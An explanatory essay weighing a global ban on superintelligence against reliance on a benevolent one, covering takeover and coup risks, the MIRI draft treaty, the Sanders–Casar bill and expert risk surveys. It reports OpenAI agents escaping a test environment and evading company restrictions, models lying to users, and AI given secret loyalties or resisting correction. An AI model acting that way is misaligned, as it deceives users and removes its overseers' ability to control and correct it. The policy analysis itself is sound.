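# Banning advanced AI or relying on a benevolent superintelligence: two ways to avoid an AI catastrophe, and their problems

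## The danger and the two proposals

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence (ASI), artificial intelligence substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many researchers believe that such a system could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and two opposed proposals aim to prevent one. The first is a legal ban on developing AI beyond a stated level. The ban would have to be worldwide, and it could be permanent or last until stated conditions are met. The second is to build a benevolent superintelligence, one that actually works for the good of people and has the power to protect them, and let it stop dangerous uses of technology, which would require it to watch the world closely.

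Supporters of each proposal tend to think it is the only one left. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti calls an international prohibition "the only solution". Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for one. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a Mindplex opinion piece against a ban, calls good superintelligence "the only viable safeguard" against bad superintelligence.

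Artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls short of superintelligence and is usually defined as AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require an AGI to match the most competent humans, but only on most tasks. Many researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because an AGI could do AI research and build a better AI researcher, which could then do the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The idea has serious critics, including David Thorstad, whom Rendall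 and colleagues cite.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing, the American company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. These results fall short of superintelligence, which would have to surpass people at everything, though Rendall and colleagues note that a few scholars already count today's systems as AGI.

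### Three kinds of catastrophe

People could use AI to cause destruction, an AI system could take control for its own ends, or a few people could use AI to take power and keep it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes much the same distinctions in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the three risks "misuse for destruction," "autonomy risks" and "misuse for seizing power," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*.

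Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) considers a case in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a very contagious and very lethal virus, and to help release it. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. It ran chemical and biological weapons programmes because its leaders had moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to start one. One historian reports that the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, though the group's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence." Because of a version of this worry, Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations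 have to apply for Mythos.

A takeover by misaligned AI does not require a malicious person. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend, even when nobody is checking, and a misaligned system pursues something else. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* gives the toy example of a superintelligence that is told to end all human suffering and might do so by painlessly killing everyone. Scher and colleagues describe a more general danger that does not depend on a badly worded request. Whatever its goals, a superintelligence might exterminate people on purpose because they could build a rival to it, or people might die as a side effect of large projects that took no account of human survival. In earlier arms races, states feared that a rival would overtake them or that war would break out, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the risk of losing control to the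 technology itself is new.

A permanent seizure of power can happen even if alignment succeeds, since an AI system may faithfully pursue a tyrant's aims. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which an army replaces its soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots follow the commander-in-chief, and the developers, in a hurry, train them to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out illegal orders, which could include orders for a coup. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A ruler with loyal machines in all those jobs would no longer need their cooperation, and could use AI systems to protect the regime's aims indefinitely. The result would be lock-in, where particular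 rulers, values or institutions can no longer change. AI developers could also be the ones who seize power. Guidelines for Anthropic's Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), count among the worst outcomes a takeover by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself."

The ban's advocates worry mostly about misaligned AI. Scher and colleagues say that fear of a takeover is the main reason for a halt, and that a halt would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states. If nobody builds a superintelligence, cults and coup plotters cannot use one. But the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing AI, so it would do less about the misuse of models already in circulation. They also concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they judge this risk to be lower than on the present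 course.

A benevolent superintelligence would mainly guard against misuse and against misaligned systems that other people build. In the Mindplex piece, it would "monitor and neutralize rogue AIs, predict threats, and enforce global standards." It would not protect against its own misalignment, so its builders would need to solve that problem first. It could stop any would-be dictator if it served everyone, but if it served its owners instead, they would rule through it. Outsiders might struggle to tell whom it served. Forethought warns that developers could give an AI system secret loyalties that are very hard to detect.

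### How a frontier model comes about

Both proposals depend on how people build these systems. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, comes from data, computing power (compute for short) and algorithms, which are the methods that turn the other two into ability. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the process begins with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, for its strength. In training, the network predicts a piece of data, such as the next word in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then refine the model by training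 it on narrower sets of examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces what is essentially a very large file of weights, which hold what the model has learned. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights in the hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Alignment is hard in large part because developers cannot read the weights as they would a program to find out what the model will do in a new situation, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal.

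Training runs are usually measured in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model's capability also depends on the methods used to train it. As these methods improve, which is called algorithmic progress, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, and a run of a given size produces a stronger model each year.

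Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is far cheaper than training one, because the weights stay fixed and only have to process the request at hand. A rule of thumb shows the size of the gap. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one), and running takes roughly two operations per weight for each token that the model reads or writes. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training data, the ratio of the whole training run to a single token of use is

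6ND / 2N = 3D.

Training on ten trillion tokens takes as much compute as reading or writing thirty trillion, so an answer of a thousand tokens uses about one thirty-billionth of the compute used in training. Models that reason at length before answering use more compute per answer, but still only a tiny fraction of what training takes.

Whoever can train a model can also run many copies of it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system at the level of human experts, provided that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. A ban could target frontier training, which takes so much money and so many chips that it is hard to hide. Once a model has been trained, a ban would have to control its weights, which are easier to hide because they are just a file.

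### The argument that leads to the choice

The reasoning that forces a choice between the two proposals is short:

1. Some AI systems could cause a catastrophe whoever builds them.
2. The ability to build such systems spreads.
3. Therefore either someone must keep everyone from building them, or something must be able to stop their harmful use.

People accept the opening premise for different reasons. Scher and colleagues accept it because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, which makes the builder's good intentions irrelevant. Nielsen would accept it even if alignment worked. He argues that a deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm, as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and that a system supplying such understanding gives dangerous power to whoever has it. Many people reject the first reason. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis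 of opinions about AI risk, records eight speakers who see AI systems as tools without a will of their own, so that any danger to civilisation must come from the people who use them. If they are right, a careful builder could keep a dangerous system safe by choosing its users, and the premise holds only if that control fails.

Nielsen reports that a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, so that it became far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Developers cannot recall such a model after release. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because other developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few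 as 1,000 examples.

But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it spreads existing abilities but cannot by itself advance the frontier. The second premise is therefore well supported for followers and more speculative for anyone hoping to reach superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would likely take a couple of years. Miotti thinks that better algorithms and chips could let small groups, perhaps even terrorists, build superintelligence, and that monitoring might become impossible within a few years. The argument requires only that these forecasts come true eventually.

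Nielsen writes that unless one organisation with an aligned superintelligence "rises to totalitarian dominance," others will build superintelligence too, and he thinks their conflicts would probably lead to disaster. He allows one exception, for forms of governance that barely exist today.

That exception bears on the first weak point, which is that the list of options may be incomplete. The "something" that "must be able to stop their harmful use" could be a weaker, temporary overseer instead of a superintelligence, like the "AI nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It could also be many defences and institutions together. Nielsen (2026) suggests this in *Which Future?*, observing that societies control fire through building materials, surveillance and institutions, not by making matches safe. The argument's conclusion calls for a benevolent superintelligence only if nothing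 weaker would be fast or thorough enough, and the three steps above do not establish this.

The other weak point is that even if one of the two options is necessary, both may be unachievable. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. Building a benevolent superintelligence requires solving alignment, and the difficulty of that problem is why Scher and colleagues want a halt. The builders would also have to finish before anyone careless built a superintelligence. That gives them a reason to hurry, and Rendall and colleagues argue that hurrying to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety.

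If neither option is fully achievable, it matters what happens when each partly succeeds. A ban with gaps might still delay superintelligence for years but, as the Mindplex piece objects, it might also leave superintelligence to rogue states and criminals. An almost benevolent superintelligence could do a great deal of good, but it would by design be strong enough to stop everyone else, possibly including the people trying to correct it.

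## What a ban would prohibit, and who is proposing one

Proposals to halt AI differ in how long the halt would last and what it would cover. A pause is temporary by design. In 2023 the signatories of an open letter, quoted in a draft U.S. Senate bill (2026), called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly.

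A conditional ban has no set end date and lasts until certain conditions are met. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, eventually signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Both conditions must hold, so the ban would continue if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still refused it. The signatories did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

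Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to ban superintelligence permanently, with no conditions for lifting the ban. Any later Congress could still repeal the law.

A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep improving their models up to that level, and nobody knows how close it is. The draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill therefore restrict weaker systems too. The bill would pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules, but its ban on superintelligence would continue after the pause ends.

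Casar has also proposed a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November he called this ban a priority for the next Congress. It would target the feedback loop that could lead from AGI to superintelligence and leave other development legal. But it is hard to decide where the loop begins. Some major technology companies were already saying in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Legislators would have to decide whether an engineer breaks the law by approving code that a model wrote for its own successor.

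Another approach is to restrict the resources developers need, such as data centres. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Companies could still train models in the data centres they already have.

### Limits on capability and limits on compute

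A law against superintelligence has to define it. Scher and colleagues define it as any AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the bill, sets a much lower threshold. Its definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

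The bill's scope depends heavily on the word "match". Press accounts such as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describe a ban on systems that exceed human ability. A system that only matches people across many domains is closer to AGI, which a few scholars think already exists. If they are right, the ban could apply to products now on sale.

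The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason magazine objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is reasonable at least for deception, since Scher and colleagues write that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. The sponsors do seem to expect existing systems to have banned traits, because their new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The amount of disruption would then depend on whether developers can remove a trait such as deception, and nobody has shown that they can do so reliably.

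Limiting capability is also difficult because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do, and by the time a test shows that it is too dangerous, it already exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but their treaty limits compute instead because inspectors can measure it in advance. The treaty links compute to capability through a legal presumption that a developer who breaks the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

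### The terms of the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the draft agreement in November 2025, and a conference version appeared in July 2026. Each member country would promise not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from building it, and to help, or at least not hinder, other members' efforts to stop outsiders. The specific limits on training follow from these promises.

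| Compute used in training | Rule | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | 16 Nvidia H100 chips reach this limit in about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | The same 16 chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions | DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) and GPT-4 (over 10²⁵) are all above it |
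| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | For DeepSeek-R1, this is a fortieth of the compute that produced it |

The times in the table come from a simple calculation. If an H100 uses a fast, low-precision number format and is busy half the time, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them reach the lower limit in

10²² / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁵ seconds,

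which is about seven days. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in a little over a day.

The upper limit is well below the compute used to train frontier models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. About 30 models had used more than 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, which lists GPT-4 as the first. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because better methods will make a training run of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

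People could keep using existing models. Many of these are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, so the draft forbids only large modifications to them.

For a training run between the two main limits, a developer would first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body, a permanent staff of specialists, could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the limits.

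The draft also restricts chips, because limits on training would have little effect if unmonitored chips were plentiful. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running old models. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Chip factories could keep producing only if inspectors could track every new AI chip, and the treaty's governing council could cap their yearly output.

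#### Restrictions on research

Algorithmic progress would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can reduce it even more, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did when it cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. If this continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI, and governments would have to monitor them too.

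The draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would decide which topics scientists may pursue under monitoring and which nobody may pursue. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

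Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as unavoidable. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that rule violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably be challenged on the same grounds, by a much larger community of researchers.

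#### Government by two countries

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would act only when both agreed, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, spread power much more widely. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by the other members, and it decided most matters by majority. It was also less strict with developers, who could start training if the agency did not answer their request within 30 days. Scher and colleagues argue that a smaller council can act faster and reflects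 the United States' and China's lead in AI. But two governments could then rewrite rules that bind everyone else.

#### From sanctions to military strikes

A country suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Members could take much harsher measures against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. A member with credible evidence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy its facilities by military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try milder measures such as economic sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could not permanently occupy territory, and it would have to stop once the threat had ended.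 The other members would promise not to treat an attack that meets these requirements as aggression. The council would review each attack, but the attacker would not need its permission first.

Scher and colleagues compare this threat to what countries already do. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the two countries reportedly built Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The researchers think stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment as it left, and it would remain a possible target.

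#### How the ban would begin and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and they sketch one possible path in four stages:

1. The United States and China jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both begin to track chips.
2. They open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs.
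3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to check compliance, and other countries start to make commitments.
4. The arrangements become a formal treaty that aims to include every country.

They call this a hypothetical scenario and recommend stopping sooner. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm just by being run, a treaty would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

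The halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it might include an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving its problems, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions appear in the explanatory text, not in the treaty's articles, which give the agreement unlimited duration and let the council amend it by consensus. Legally, the ban would last until Washington and Beijing agreed to relax it, whether or not alignment researchers had succeeded.

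### Three hard cases

Suppose a company trains a model that only predicts which molecules could work as drugs and is nowhere near superintelligence on any definition. The draft treaty would still require approval if training took more than 10²² FLOP, though the technical body could grant an exemption, and research on drug discovery would stay legal. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company's risk would come from the list of precursor traits. A model that is good at finding drugs may also be good at finding poisons, and a regulator could count that as help with chemical weapons. Casar surely does not intend this result, since Roll Call reports that he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but the outcome would depend on the exact wording of the rules.

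Inspectors could approve a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just under the treaty's upper limit, but a run of that size could produce a more dangerous model as training methods improve. If methods kept improving threefold a year despite the research restrictions, then after four years such a run would match one 81 times larger today, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well past the level of GPT-4. The technical body could test models in this range and lower the limits in response. The treaty also forbids building a superintelligence "by any means," including with runs under the limit. Developers may still be able to avoid the limits by splitting up the work, because the limits apply to each training run and the definitions do not settle whether several runs on the same model add up.

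The hardest case for the treaty is an existing model that gets more computing time for each question. Many models give better answers when they can reason for longer, but the extra time does not change the weights, so it does not count as training and the treaty permits it. Scher and colleagues know that this is a weakness. In August 2025 they warned that controls on running existing models would be more invasive, and they thought that running these models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That view is already out of date, because Anthropic's newest model solved open problems in physics during testing, and a system that can do that may be able to help with AI research too.

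The Sanders–Casar definition deals with longer reasoning more directly, since it includes systems that somebody can "easily" modify to reach human-level performance. Letting a model think for an hour instead of a minute might well count as an easy modification. A product could then be legal when released and illegal a year later, without any further training, because its users had learned to get better performance from it.

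### Who supports a ban

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and would need its approval before releasing them to the public. People who tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. The sponsors do not explain how officials would destroy a system that could by definition disempower humanity, so the ban would depend almost entirely on stopping developers before they build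 one.

The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied heavily on an incident that July, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet without permission and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. It also quoted past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Casar argued that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments and its own tolerance for risk.

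Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Cappelletti nevertheless thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The parties do have some common ground. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, both oppose new data centres.

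Some people who fear advanced AI think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years. But he objects that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would adopt it alone. The bill partly addresses these objections by committing the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. However, American companies would have to stop before any such agreement existed, and some people in the industry oppose a compulsory pause on those terms.

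Heads of leading AI companies have said that they would accept a slowdown if others joined in. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Such statements are easy to make while the condition remains unmet, but they suggest that these companies would resist an enforceable agreement less than a law that binds only one country.

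The US government opposes such an agreement. On 22 September, at the UN General Assembly, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Technology executives were urging the UN to act that same week (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). China's president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington on a state visit, and Sanders pressed Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China, on "basic inspections and safety standards."

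The British government wants international rules on AI, but its plan would not ban superintelligence. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office reported that Andy Burnham called on countries on 30 November to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first.

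The draft treaty cannot begin without China, so China's position matters most. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence that people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, but it does not commit the government to accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres.

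## The case for a ban, premise by premise

The argument for a worldwide ban on superintelligence has five premises:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would carry a substantial risk of human extinction.
2. Nobody will remove that risk before such systems arrive.
3. A system built anywhere would endanger everyone, so the ban must be global.
4. A ban would lower the total risk.
5. Societies tolerate no comparable risk elsewhere.

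### How likely extinction is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are close to certain of extinction. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that even this risk is unacceptable.

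People can reach estimates this far apart without disagreeing about much. For AI to cause extinction, training has to produce a system with aims its makers did not intend, those aims have to be incompatible with human survival, and the system has to defeat anyone who tries to stop it. Someone who thinks each step is 98% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of extinction at about 94%, while someone who gives the steps 50%, 50% and 40% would put it at 10%.

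AI Impacts ran the best-known survey on the question in 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, according to its *FAQ*. One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. On a separate question, about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

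Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take an "existential-risk perspective" from the start. If many sceptics also declined, the survey's risk estimates would be too high. Based on a small informal poll, AI Impacts thinks such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents. Suppose that is right, that all of them would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which for one set of extinction questions was still 5%. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so the result is not due to worried specialists.

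Researchers have since asked other groups about other outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts gave estimates over three rounds and could revise them after reading each other's reasons. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covered 59 people at a meeting on existential risk. The newest figures come from a panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

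| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Median 5% (10% on one wording) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities, within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |
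| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow |

The 2026 expert panel comes closest to the premise, because its rapid scenario assumes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Killing everyone is harder than killing a tenth of the population, so the median expert's estimate for extinction can be at most 10%. But the question doesn't cover a takeover that most people survive. The 21.5% figure is weak evidence about extinction, since a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Most of the safety leaders had already decided that the danger was serious before the survey.

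A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of disaster, because a researcher can believe in that chance and still worry more about fraud that is happening now.

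#### Christiano's warning

Some people close to the leading companies now give much higher numbers. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the risk at "something like a coin flip." By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military.

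In an interview with Patel a week later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking for himself, not for the board. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was alarmed partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

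An AI takeover might not cause extinction, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction within 300 years at around 25%. Multiplying this by Christiano's estimate of about 50% gives roughly 12%, close to the familiar 10%, though the extinction could come long after the takeover. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

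All these numbers are informed guesses. Nobody has a tested model that produces them, and even AI Impacts calls its respondents' forecasts rough estimates. They are too rough to establish any exact figure, but they are good evidence that people who know the field do not consider the danger negligible. Only a minority of those people think catastrophe is nearly certain.

### The objection that superintelligence does not exist

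Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, rejects the premise altogether. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, his reply to Miotti in Persuasion, he argues that governments cannot ban something that does not exist. In his view, no test distinguishes a superintelligence from today's systems, or research that leads to one from research that does not, so lawmakers would have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models too.

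Governments do ban things before anyone makes them. Many countries outlawed human cloning although nobody had cloned a person, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade countries to station nuclear weapons in orbit before any had done so. But a court can recognise a cloned child or an orbiting warhead, so Kaplan's point about the missing test is the stronger half of the objection. The draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting compute, which inspectors can measure. As Kaplan partly predicted, the limits would also stop a good deal of harmless work, though existing models could stay on the market.

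Kaplan also doubts that a superintelligence would be dangerous. AI systems may improve themselves, he says, but every such process reaches a limit, just as no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. That is surely true, but the limit for intelligence could be far above the human level. He also argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, citing the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and then simply finished their assigned task. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and told the system to look for ways to attack, so the incident is weak evidence of rebellion. It better supports a different worry, that a system can do serious harm while pursuing a goal people gave it.

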